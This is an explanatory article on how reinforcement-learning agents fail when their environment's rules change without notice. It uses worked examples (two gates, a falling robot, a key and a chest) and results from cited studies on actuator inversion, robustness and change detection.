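# How reinforcement-learning agents fail when their environment changes silently

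## What it means for an environment to change silently

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a web shop, or a robot's own body and the floor under it. Most of the theory assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same from the start of training to the end of use. In practice, motors wear out and elevator passengers change their habits, and an agent that learned the old rules keeps acting on them. Such a change is silent if no signal announces it and the agent's observations keep the same form and look. Only the outcomes of actions can then reveal the change.

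### Agents, rewards and policies

At each time step, the environment is in some state, meaning everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that scores the result. The environment then moves to its next state. An observation may show nearly all of the state, as a chess board does, or only part of it, as a robot's camera does.

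The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule, written p(s′, r | s, a), for the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, these probabilities don't depend on earlier history.

A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

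G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts the further away it is. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps further away counts for about a third as much. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, which learns by adjusting its weights. A policy is called frozen if the developers stop adjusting its weights once training ends.

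The rule p(s′, r | s, a) has no time index. A regime is a period during which that rule, covering both transitions and rewards, stays fixed, and a change point is the time step at which one regime gives way to the next. Things in the environment can still move within a regime. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move by one cell at every step. The agent sees something new each time, but the rule stays the same until the obstacles start to move at random or two cells at a time.

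### The two gates

A small environment is enough to show the problem. At each step the agent picks the left gate or the right gate, and earns a reward of 1 if that gate opens and 0 if it stays shut. In regime A the left gate opens with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.2. In regime B the probabilities are swapped. The screen shows the same picture of two closed gates at every step of both regimes.

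An agent that learns in regime A will settle on always going left, which earns an average reward of 0.8 per step. After a change point to regime B, the screen looks the same, but the same policy earns 0.2 per step, while always going right would earn 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the expected return of going left drops from 8 to 2.

### The hidden-mode model

Choi, Yeung and Zhang modeled this kind of situation as a hidden-mode Markov decision process in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. The model consists of several MDPs, called modes, that share their states and actions but may differ in transitions and rewards. Exactly one mode is active at any time. At every step, the active mode m switches to mode n with a fixed probability x(m, n), regardless of what the agent does. The agent observes the state but never the mode. A mode is a set of rules, and a regime is a stretch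 of time under one mode, so a mode that returns starts a new regime. The example with the two gates is about the smallest interesting case, with two modes, two actions and a single state.

Their main illustration is an elevator system with a morning rush, an evening rush and a quiet mode. The controller observes where the elevators are and which buttons people have pressed, but not the pattern of arrivals behind those requests. It also can't influence events such as an emergency meeting that sends half the building to one floor. In their worked experiment, cars from two directions share one open lane, and a pair of traffic lights lets one side through at a time. In one mode, cars are waiting on the left with probability 0.3 and on the right with probability 0.1. A second mode reverses these probabilities, and a third has 0.3 on both sides. The system receives a penalty of 1 whenever a car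 waits on either side. Its eight states record only whether cars are waiting on each side and which side the lights last let through, and all eight occur in every mode.

Choi and colleagues describe switches as relatively infrequent in real tasks, but their definition does not require this. The frequency of switches affects how well an agent can do. If a coin toss chose the mode of the two gates at every step, the past would carry no information about the present and no strategy could average more than 0.5. If the mode switches with probability 0.01 per step, a regime lasts 100 steps on average and the agent can learn a good deal from recent outcomes. Choi and colleagues call learning in an environment that changes with no regularity at all an impossible task.

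A fixed chance of switching at each step is a poor fit for environments whose modes have typical durations. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a later variant in which the environment stays in each mode for a randomly drawn length of time. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) keeps the original arrangement, in which a Markov chain switches between environments without the agent's knowledge.

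### Why the current observation is not enough

A hidden-mode MDP is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent's observation does not determine the state. In the POMDP version, the true state is the pair (m, s) of mode and visible state, and the observation is s alone. The probability of moving from (m, s) to (n, s′) is the chance of the mode switch, x(m, n), times the chance that mode m takes the system from s to s′ under the chosen action. The rules of this larger process never change. An apparent change in the rules is a change in the mode, which is the part of the state the agent cannot see.

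The hidden-mode model is still useful because it has fewer unknowns to learn than a general POMDP. With M modes, N states and K actions, the hidden-mode model has N²MK + M² parameters and the equivalent POMDP has M²N²K. For the traffic problem, the totals are 393 and 1,152 parameters.

A policy that reads only the current observation cannot tell the modes apart, since the same observation occurs in all of them and the policy must respond to it in the same way each time. Williams and Singh (1998), in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, studied policies of this type, which give a probability distribution over actions for each observation and use nothing else. With the two gates there is only one observation, so a memoryless policy comes down to a single number q, the probability of going left. Its average reward is

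- in regime A: 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q
- in regime B: 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

The two lines add up to 1 for every q, so whatever the policy gains in one regime it loses in the other. It does equally well in both only if it tosses a coin, which earns 0.5. An oracle, a reference agent that is told the current regime and acts optimally in it, earns 0.8 in both.

To close that gap, the agent has to use its history. A run of shut left gates points to regime B, but a single one is weak evidence because the left gate also stays shut one time in five in regime A. In the elevator, the evidence is in the sequence of states, where Choi and colleagues look for it. With the two gates, the state never changes, so all the evidence is in the rewards, which a frozen policy that takes only the screen as input does not receive.

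### What changes, and at what pace

A silent change can alter an environment's transitions or its rewards. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and changed the transition rules without announcing it. *GLOVE* (2026), also about language-model agents, gives two examples in which the rewards change while the transitions stay the same. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the map stays fixed, but the best goal tile becomes an inferior trap and another tile becomes the best goal. In a simulated web shop, the instruction still asks for a "warm color", but the environment now rewards red instead of yellow.

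The effect of an action command can also change, as when a weakened motor produces a smaller movement from the same command. Mathematically, this is a change in transitions, since p(s′, r | s, a) differs for the same a. But Run and Ding (2026) list it separately in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, because when an agent consults a record of its past actions, the old entries no longer refer to the same intervention.

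These categories describe the environment, and the agent may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose someone crosses the wires in regime A, so that the command "left" sends the agent to the right gate. The always-left policy now earns 0.2 per step, just as it would if the gates had swapped. The agent should switch to the command "right" in both cases, so the ambiguity is harmless here, though the difference would matter to an engineer repairing the system.

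Changes also differ in pace. The swap of the gates is abrupt. In a gradual version, the left gate's probability would fall by 0.001 per step, taking 600 steps to get from 0.8 to 0.2. Gradual drift doesn't fit the idea of a regime well, so researchers usually treat it as a long chain of short regimes that barely differ from their neighbours. Other changes are recurrent, meaning that regime A comes back, as the morning rush does every day. Choi and colleagues designed their model for recurrent changes. They objected that learners that only track the latest conditions have to start over when familiar conditions return.

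### Where silent changes come from

Wear is the most familiar cause. It can violate the hidden-mode model's assumption that modes switch independently of the agent's actions, because a robot that uses one joint heavily wears that joint out. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) distinguishes passive change, which past actions do not influence, from change that they help cause. Choi and colleagues recognized this limitation and proposed that in such cases the modes should follow their own MDP, so that actions can affect them.

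A software update can alter what a command does while its name stays the same. Run and Ding give remapped tool interfaces as one example of the shifts that agents face.

The third cause needs no fault or modification anywhere. Other agents in the same environment may be learning. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, works through the case of a game whose overall rules never change. From the position of one player, the chance of reaching a next state depends on what the others do, so that player's effective transition rule is an average over the others' policies:

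P_e(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · π_e(b | s)

Here b stands for the other players' actions and π_e for their policies in episode e. The game's rule P is the same in every episode, but π_e changes as the other players learn, so P_e changes too. If a rival learned to reach the left gate first and bar it, the always-left agent's reward would fall even though the gates still worked as before.

### Announced, silent and dormant changes

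How much an agent can find out about a change depends partly on what it is told. *NS-Gym* (2025), a software framework for simulating changing environments, lets the experimenter set the level of notification. At the lowest level, the agent gets a yes-or-no flag that some parameter has changed. The next level adds the size of the change, and the highest can supply a full model of the new environment for planning. The framework also covers problems in which the agent gets no notice. With only a flag, the agent at the gates would know to stop trusting its old habit but not which gate is now better, although it could work that out if there were only two known regimes.

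An agent that gets no notice of a change has to detect it from outcomes. *GLOVE* calls this implicit drift. In its FrozenLake and web-shop tests, the task looks the same after the change, and only reward or success reveals it. The swap from A to B is this kind of change for the always-left agent, which gets evidence quickly because it keeps meeting shut gates.

A dormant change is a silent change that leaves outcomes unchanged under the agent's current behaviour. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) gives the example of a robot losing power in a joint that its present task does not use. Similarly, if only the right gate had changed, from 0.2 to 0.9, the always-left agent would still earn 0.8 and have no reason to suspect that it could do better. An agent that sometimes tried the right gate would notice the change. Whether a change is dormant therefore depends on the policy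 as well as the environment.

### Changed rules and corrupted sensors

A broken camera can ruin an agent's performance as thoroughly as a changed rule, and the two are easy to lump together. Wibowo and colleagues separate them by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The factors cover, in order, the state, the observation it produces, the action, the next state and the reward. Each can change without the others, though the state is a separate source of change only at the start of an episode. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a 30 × 30 grid world and altered one factor at a time after 250 episodes of training.

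| Component | Alteration in the grid world | Change of regime? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | No |
| Observation mechanism | The agent's local view shifts by one cell along both axes | No |
| Policy implementation | The software rounds the network's outputs before it picks an action | No |
| Transitions | Obstacles that stood still move by one cell per step | Yes |
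| Rewards | The target pays 1 instead of 10, hitting an obstacle costs 1 instead of 10, and each move costs 0.1 instead of 0.0001 | Yes |

The last column uses the earlier definition of a regime, which counts only transitions and rewards. (Wibowo and colleagues instead use "interaction regime" to mean whether a change falls between training and deployment, during operation, or both.) Of the two changes of regime, only the new rewards are silent, because any agent with a moving obstacle in its field of view can see that it has begun to move.

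A silent change makes the old policy wrong even though the agent observes its environment correctly, whereas a corrupted sensor leaves a policy that would still work if the observations were accurate. The two problems can also do different amounts of damage. Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse results for a policy trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to control a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The policy scored 5,751 without added noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the score to 901 when it affected the observations, and to 3,790 when it affected the actions after the policy had chosen them, which the taxonomy counts as a change of transitions. This comparison does not establish that sensor faults are worse in general, because noise of the same numerical size may not be equally severe in both places.

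The distinction also doesn't let an agent identify which kind of change has occurred. Wibowo and colleagues give another example, with two possible starting positions, left and right. At first the camera is accurate and 70 per cent of episodes begin on the left. Later only 30 per cent do, but by then the camera swaps the two sides. The agent sees "left" at the start of 70 per cent of episodes in both situations, and nothing looks wrong until it moves and the picture moves the wrong way. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of working out from such data which component changed.

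## Why a policy that worked can fail abruptly

A frozen policy can go from near-perfect to useless at a single change point, even when the rules change only slightly. A small new risk may recur at every step until it dominates the outcome. A command may start to have the opposite effect, so actions that used to earn reward now reduce it. A controller may compensate for a disturbance up to some limit and lose control just beyond it. Any of these can ruin performance before a monitor detects the change.

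### Small risks that compound

Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and never falls. With γ = 0.99, its value, meaning its expected return from where it stands, is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A new floor surface then adds a 1 per cent chance per step of a fall from which the robot can't get up, and a fallen robot earns nothing. Since the future now pays only if the robot stays upright, its value V satisfies

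V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50. With a 5 per cent chance of falling, the value is about 17. Most of the damage comes from the first small dose of risk: the first percentage point costs about 50 units of value, and the next four together cost about 33.

The simulation lemma puts a general limit on losses of this kind. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its classic form for rewards between 0 and 1:

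|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here V and V̂ are the values of the same policy, from the same state, in two environments. ε_R is the largest difference in expected reward in any state. ε_T is the largest difference in next-state probabilities, measured by adding the absolute differences over all next states. For the robot with a 1 per cent risk, ε_T is 0.02, because the probability of "upright" decreases by 0.01 and that of "fallen" increases by 0.01.

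Only the reward term applies to the two gates. Their rewards differ by 0.6 per step under the always-left policy, so with γ = 0.9 the term is 0.6/0.1 = 6, which equals the drop from 8 to 2. The transition term is more dangerous because it is divided by the square of 1 − γ. This is because a wrong transition can leave the agent in a state where every later reward is worse, while a wrong reward affects only the step where it occurs.

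For the falling robot, the classic lemma allows a loss of up to 99 at 1 per cent risk and up to 495 at 5 per cent, although the robot has only 100 to lose. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the usual proof, which in effect misplaces a fresh share of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than there is. They track the overlap between the two environments' state distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of that overlap, so at 1 per cent risk at least 37 per cent is left after 100 steps. Their improved bound is

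|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

and the robot's losses of 49.7 and 83.2 meet it exactly. In fact, Lobel and Parr prove that the bound is tight with the same kind of example: one state pays 1, the other pays 0, and the changed environment leaks probability from the first to the second. For a given ε_T, then, an unrecoverable fall is about as bad as a change in transitions can be.

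Many changes do much less harm. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the difference in transitions over the states and actions the policy visits. A change elsewhere adds nothing to the bound, so a dormant change does not hurt the agent's performance under its current behaviour.

A policy's value can also fall while the policy remains optimal. If every possible gait slips on the new floor, 50 may be the best attainable value. Lobel and Parr also show that if a policy is optimal in one environment, its value in the other is below the best attainable there by at most twice the simulation-lemma bound.

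### Commands that reverse

A policy can fail the first time it uses a command whose effect has been reversed. For example, when a pole balanced on a cart leans left, a good policy pushes the cart left to get back underneath it. If someone reverses the motor's wiring, the same command sends the cart right and the pole falls faster. The policy responds to the bigger lean by pushing harder, again in the wrong direction. It does worse than an agent that pushes at random, which would push the right way some of the time.

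Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, call this actuator inversion. They define it with a hidden sign c, equal to +1 or −1, that multiplies every action:

P^c(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, c·a)

The Actuator Inversion Benchmark is a set of simulated control tasks, including a cart with a pole, a running cheetah and a reaching arm. Most tasks vary two hidden quantities, together called the context. In the overlapping tasks, these are continuous properties such as mass, friction or gravity, and a single policy can do well across the whole range. In most non-overlapping tasks, one of the two quantities reverses the sign of the controls or swaps control channels, so any policy without memory must do badly in at least one context.

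The researchers trained each agent on 20 contexts in parallel, then tested it on those contexts, on 20 new ones from the same ranges and on 20 from outside those ranges, with 10 runs per context and 10 random seeds. The table gives returns over all three sets, scaled using fixed return bounds for each task.

| Agent | What it can use to choose actions | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
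|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | The current observation only | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago | Its history, through a recurrent network | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Concat | The true context, as an extra input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | The true context, which sets some network weights | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DMA*-SH | A context inferred from recent steps, which sets some network weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

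The agent without memory or context matches Concat on the overlapping tasks but falls far behind every other agent on the other tasks. Part of this contrast is expected because Benad and colleagues sorted the tasks partly by how well strong context-unaware agents did on them, though the size of the gap is still informative.

In DMA*-SH, the paper's own method, an encoder compresses a window of recent transitions into eight numbers. A hypernetwork (a network that outputs weights for other networks) turns those numbers into weights for a small module. The policy, the action-value estimate and a model that predicts the next state all share these weights, but only that model's prediction error trains the hypernetwork.

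The argument for generating weights from the context is that reversal is a multiplication by −1. A standard ReLU network that receives the context as an extra input can only approximate the product of context and state, because it is piecewise linear in its inputs. A network whose weights depend on the context can compute that product exactly. This may be why DMA*-SH beat Concat by 11.5 per cent on contexts outside the training ranges, even though Concat was given the true context and DMA*-SH had to infer it. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplication.

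Inference has its own risk in these tasks, because an agent that mistakes one sign for the other applies the opposite control law. Benad and colleagues note that performance does not decline gradually between the two. Their experiments hold the context fixed within each episode, so the returns measure how well agents cope with reversed controls, but not how they respond when the controls reverse partway through an episode.

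Software can scramble commands just as wiring can. *ActionShift* (Attri) studies the interface between a robot policy's output and the controller that carries it out. Seven settings define this interface: which output drives which axis, the sign and the scale of each output, whether outputs are displacements or absolute positions, the reference frame, the delay, and whether the gripper command is inverted. The benchmark silently changes these settings but keeps the physics the same.

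Attri froze policies for four simulated cube-handling tasks. Under the normal interface, each policy succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of test episodes. When the interface had hidden changes, success fell to 0.0 per cent for picking up a cube and 0.3 per cent for pushing one. The same frozen policies succeeded in 100 per cent of episodes on both tasks when a translator that knew the settings converted their commands, so they had lost none of their skill at handling cubes. The success rate of policies trained by imitating demonstrations, rather than by reinforcement learning, also fell, from around 60 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, which suggests that the learning method does not cause the failure.

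An agent can fix a swapped channel by relabelling its commands, but handling a delay takes a skill that the original policy never learned. When commands took effect two to four steps late, full knowledge of the interface raised success only to 2.7 per cent for picking and 15.3 per cent for pushing. A policy that was trained with random delays, and received its last four commands as input, reached 52.8 and 41.5 per cent.

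*ActionShift* is a single-author preprint that reports only simulation results. One altered interface can combine several changes, so the paper's near-zero scores don't show how much harm a reversed sign does by itself.

### An exhausted stability margin

When mass or friction changes, commands usually still push the system in the right direction, and a feedback controller can often compensate because it reads the state and corrects the accumulated error at every step. A heavier load causes larger errors, but the controller makes larger corrections and the reward hardly changes. This works until the motors reach their maximum force or the errors grow faster than the corrections can reduce them.

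*DeepMimic* (2018), a study of simulated characters that learn acrobatic skills, measured such limits. Its researchers pushed a humanoid's pelvis for 0.2 seconds mid-movement and raised the force in steps of 10 newtons until the character fell. The walking policy withstood 240 newtons from behind and the running policy 720. The backflip policy withstood 440 newtons forwards but only 100 sideways. None of the policies had been trained with such pushes, and the researchers suspected that random exploration noise in the policies' actions had made them robust.

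In each of those tests, increasing the force by one step turned a recovery into a fall. Success rates over many trials can change much more gradually. *PiHand* (2026) tested three policies for simulated hands that grasp and move objects, each trained at one friction level and one object density. One policy builds on a learned model of how hands and objects interact, another builds on a model of hand motion alone, and the third learned without either. The table shows their success rates, in per cent, on objects they had not trained on, at different object masses.

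| Object mass | Hand–object model | Hand-motion model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 72.1 | 63.9 | 59.7 |
| Normal | 72.4 | 62.8 | 58.5 |
| Double | 71.4 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| Four times | 64.0 | 20.6 | 27.6 |

Performance declined gradually in these tests. The policy with the hand–object model succeeded almost as often when mass doubled and began to fail more often at higher masses, while the one with the hand-motion model lost over a third of its successes at double mass. At normal mass their success rates were only about 10 percentage points apart, so performance before a change is a poor guide to how much change a policy can tolerate. Halving the friction reduced the successes of all three policies by between 5 and 8 per cent. The sweep used a single training seed, so small differences mean little.

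*Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025) reports an abrupt failure in a simulated robot that had learned to roll on flat ground. On uneven ground, the robot rolled stably with height variations of ±1.0 centimetre (about 16 per cent of the length of its unextended leg), succeeded about a quarter of the time at 1.25 to 1.5 centimetres, and failed above that. The experiment changed the shape of the ground instead of friction or mass, but the mechanism is the same, because the gait can correct small errors in foot placement only up to a point.

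Average performance can decline gradually even if every individual case fails abruptly. A single grasp either holds or slips, and a single walker either recovers or falls, but different objects and movements have different breaking points, so averaging over many of them smooths out the abrupt failures. The average can therefore be misleadingly reassuring for someone who runs one robot on one task.

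Once the margin is gone, the agent also enters states it never trained on. *PiHand* shows how narrow the familiar region can be. Its expert policies learned in episodes that ended as soon as the object strayed too far from its intended path, with a limit that tightened from 5 centimetres to 2. When the researchers later used these experts to teach another network, they stopped any episode in which the error exceeded 5 centimetres, because they considered the experts' guidance unreliable beyond that point. A deployed robot has no such stop, and a change that pushes it slightly past its margin may raise its risk of falling from almost nothing to 5 per cent per step. By the earlier calculation, that alone lowers its value from 100 to 17.

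### Why a confident policy can still be wrong

It would be convenient if a policy became hesitant when its rules stopped holding. Engineers can measure hesitation with entropy, which for a policy π and an observation o is

H = −Σ_a π(a | o) log₂ π(a | o)

With two actions, the policy's entropy H is 1 bit when the agent picks each action equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. An agent that picks the left gate with probability 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits and earns an average of 0.794 per step in regime A. After the swap, it sees the same picture and applies the same weights, so its entropy is unchanged, but its average earnings fall to 0.206 per step.

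The entropy formula includes neither the regime nor the reward. A policy's entropy is low because concentrating on one action earned high reward in training. If the policy is frozen and reads only the current observation, its entropy can't change while the observations stay the same. Attri describes the result for a robot with a scrambled interface, which "acts confidently and wrongly". When the agent drifts into unfamiliar states, the policy's entropy may change, but nothing in its training guarantees that it will rise.

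Unlike the entropy of a policy's actions, the entropy of a belief about the environment changes with observed outcomes. Some of Attri's adapters, for example, assign a probability to each of nine candidate interfaces, make small test movements and update those probabilities from what happens.

### Training one policy for many regimes

Developers can prepare a policy for change in advance. In domain randomisation, they vary the simulator's properties during training and look for the policy with the highest average return. In a robust MDP, they specify a set of possible transition rules and look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set.

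Training one policy across varied conditions can work well when the regimes call for similar behaviour. Benad and colleagues found that plain domain randomisation was enough for their walking task, where gravity and actuator strength vary. A related approach trains the policy against an opponent that disturbs it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained simulated robots at one mass and one friction level and tested them at many others. The resulting policies earned significantly more reward than the baseline for most combinations of mass and friction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also varied mass and friction together, over 10 seeds, and found that its returns fell more slowly than other methods' as conditions moved away from those in training.

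A policy that is safe everywhere may be unnecessarily slow where there is no danger. Suppose the robot from the first example has a fast gait that gets a reward of 1 per step and a careful gait that gets 0.7. The robot never falls on a dry floor with either gait, but on an icy floor it falls with probability 0.05 per step when it uses the fast gait and never when it uses the careful one.

| Gait | Value on a dry floor | Value on an icy floor |
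|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 17 |
| Careful | 70 | 70 |

A robust MDP that includes both floors selects the careful gait. If the floor stays dry, this choice reduces the robot's value by 30 per cent for as long as it operates. Domain randomisation selects the careful gait only if more than about 36 per cent of the training floors are icy. Below that share, the fast gait still has the best average, so training on ice gives no protection.

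Training a policy to handle disturbances also tends to protect it only within the range it was trained on. *TACT-ful* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to yield to external forces and then loaded it with extra weight on flat ground. With 15 kilograms at the pelvis or the wrists, its policy succeeded in 76 to 79 per cent of trials, against 67 to 76 per cent for a baseline. With 25 kilograms at the pelvis, its policy succeeded in only 47.5 per cent, against 60.0 per cent for the baseline. The researchers attribute the reversal to the policy overcompensating for a shift in the centre of mass beyond any it met in training.

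Where regimes demand opposite actions, a wider training range cannot help a policy without memory. Benad and colleagues give a short proof for actuator inversion. Write J₊(π) and J₋(π) for the returns of a policy π with normal and reversed controls, and −π for its mirror image, which gives the opposite of every command. Running π with reversed controls is the same as running −π with normal ones, so J₋(π) = J₊(−π). If both signs are equally common in training, the average return is

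½[J₊(π) + J₋(π)] = ½[J₊(π) + J₊(−π)]

If a policy and its mirror image can't both do well under normal controls, so that their returns never add up to more than 2Δ, then no memoryless policy can average more than Δ, however long it trains. This assumption is reasonable for a task such as reaching a target, because a policy that moves the arm towards the target has a mirror image that moves it away. It would be false for a task that rewards both directions equally.

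For the two gates, this limit is the 0.5 per step that the coin toss earns. If regime A supplies 70 per cent of training instead of half, a policy that goes left with probability q averages 0.38 + 0.24q per step. This average is highest at q = 1, so domain randomisation again produces the always-left policy, which still earns 0.2 per step in regime B. A robust objective would choose the coin toss, which earns 0.3 less per step in regime A than always going left.

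Amago outperformed domain randomisation on the non-overlapping tasks, which suggests that memory can remove the obstacle. However, some of the difference may come from Amago's much larger network.

### Shifts that do no harm

A mismatch between training and use does not always hurt performance. In the *PiHand* tests, higher friction made grasping easier for every policy. At three times the normal friction, the success rate of the policy with the hand–object model rose from 72.4 to 78.2 per cent without retraining.

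In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built 60 variants of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout, many by adding random noise to the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The noise made possible some transitions that could never occur in the original game. In each noisy game, they compared agents trained in that game with agents trained in the noise-free original. Oddly, in several variants the agents from the noise-free game scored higher, and the gap lasted to the end of 1,000 training episodes. The same happened with more meaningful changes, such as PacMan ghosts that teleport.

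No policy can outperform a game's optimal policy, so the agents trained with noise must not have learned the optimal policy for the noisy game, probably because noise made it harder to learn. Consistent with this, Bono and colleagues found that agents trained without noise did as well or better when both kinds of agent had explored nearly the same states and actions. But when their exploration had diverged, the agents trained with noise tended to do better, presumably because the others had missed situations that mattered in the noisy game.

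The study's main results are averages over 500 agents per condition, all small agents that store a separate value for every state and action in a table. Bono and colleagues compare two ways of preparing agents for a noisy game, and both kinds of agent scored lower when the noise was stronger. They do not follow one agent through a change, so the experiment does not measure how much a sudden change lowers performance. It does weaken the assumption that an agent always does best if it trains under the conditions it will later face.

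## Telling bad luck from a changed environment

When the left gate stays shut, the gates may have swapped, or the agent may just have been unlucky. A noise-driven failure is a poor result caused by randomness within an unchanged regime, while a shift-driven failure is caused by a change of regime that has made the policy wrong. After a noise-driven failure, the agent should keep its policy and average over more evidence. But if the regime has changed, it should discard its old evidence, which describes rules that no longer hold.

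Suppose an always-left agent estimates its success rate from its last 100 steps. In regime A, where the true rate is 0.8, this estimate has a standard error of 0.04. An estimate from the last 10 steps has a standard error of 0.13, so the longer record is much better while the environment stays the same. Ten steps after a swap to regime B, however, the 100-step estimate has only dropped to about 0.74, while the 10-step estimate is near the new rate of 0.2. Run and Ding make a similar point that keeping the whole history can be adequate for estimating a reward gradually but harmful after an abrupt remapping of actions.

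### What separates the two causes

A single shut gate, or a short run of them, looks the same in both regimes. Over 1,000 steps of regime A with no change, an agent that always goes left will have about six separate runs of three or more failures on average. If it gave up on the left gate after every such run, it would do so needlessly about six times.

Failures tend to persist longer when the environment has changed than when the agent has had bad luck. Even after three shut gates in regime A, the chance that the next one stays shut is still 0.2, whereas after a swap it is 0.8 at every step until the new regime ends.

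Failures may also depend on the action. After a swap, the right gate opens four times in five, so the agent can recover by going right. If both gates had jammed, going right would not help, but the agent would have to try it to find out. A difference in failures between actions is suggestive evidence at best, because ordinary randomness can affect some actions more than others.

Finally, after bad luck, the old policy's average reward recovers without any change to the policy. The always-left agent returns to an average of 0.8 in regime A, but in regime B it keeps earning an average of 0.2 unless regime A returns. If a failure is irreversible, as when a robot slips by chance and can't get up, the reward won't recover either, so a fair comparison has to restart the robot on its feet.

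The old policy can also remain optimal after a lasting drop in reward, as on the floor where every gait slips. An agent would gain nothing by discarding its policy there.

### The key and the chest

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) calculates how many failures should make an agent switch tools. The agent plays a text puzzle in which a locked chest blocks the exit and it has two tools to try, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80 per cent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5 per cent of games the rule has changed, and the key never works while the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing".

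Write ν for the prior probability of a change, here 0.05. The key fails by bad luck with probability 0.2, and it always fails if the rule has changed. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in a change after k failures of the key is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds that the rule has changed start at 1 to 19, and each failure multiplies them by 5, because a failure is five times as likely under the changed rule as under the original one.

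| Failures of the key | Odds of a change | Belief in a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| 2 | 25 to 19 | 57% |
| 3 | 125 to 19 | 87% |

Now suppose the agent has one attempt left. The hammer wins only if the rule has changed, which has probability π. The key wins if the rule has not changed and the key doesn't fail by bad luck, which has probability 0.8(1 − π). Switching is therefore better when

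π > 0.8(1 − π), which gives π > 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.44

The threshold is below one half because the key is unreliable even when nothing has changed. An ideal agent tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer. With two attempts left, the choice of tool matters less because the agent can try each one once. After one failure, trying both tools wins 84 per cent of the time in either order, compared with 76 per cent for trying the key twice more.

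The number of failures that justifies a last-chance switch depends on the prior and the noise. If only 1 per cent of rules changed, two failures would raise the agent's belief in a change to just 20 per cent, and it should wait for a third failure. If 5 per cent of rules changed but the key worked only half the time, each failure would double the odds of a change. The belief needed to justify switching would fall to one third, but the agent would still need four failures to reach it.

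Detecting a change in the puzzle is simpler than detecting most silent changes, for two reasons. A single success with the key proves that its rule has not changed, whereas an open left gate only divides the odds of regime B by four. The chest also keeps the same rule for the whole game, so the agent's earlier failures remain valid evidence. An agent whose environment can change at any step must consider that the change may have come after it gathered most of its evidence.

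### How reward training alters the decision to switch

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes an agent stick with a familiar tool after it fails, as one might expect when that tool earns most of the rewards. They used small language models trained from scratch on 9 million games. A scripted player generated the games, and after each failure it switched tools with a probability equal to its belief that the rule had changed. The models learned to switch in the same way. For a rule that changes 5 per cent of the time, they gave the hammer a probability of 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two, very close to the ideal beliefs.

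The researchers then trained the models further, rewarding them only when the agent left the room in time. The probability of switching to the hammer fell from 22 to 10 per cent after one failure, when the key is still the better bet, and rose from 56 to 77 per cent after two, when the hammer is better. When the rule changes 30 per cent of the time, one failure is enough to justify switching, and the probability of switching after one failure rose from 67 to 84 per cent. The models' choices stopped matching the ideal beliefs because the reward did not depend on calibration. On new problems, this training closed between 74 and 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original models and the optimal policy.

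This worked only if the original model already switched often enough. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that almost never tries the hammer therefore gets almost no chance to learn that the hammer works, while it keeps earning rewards with the key.

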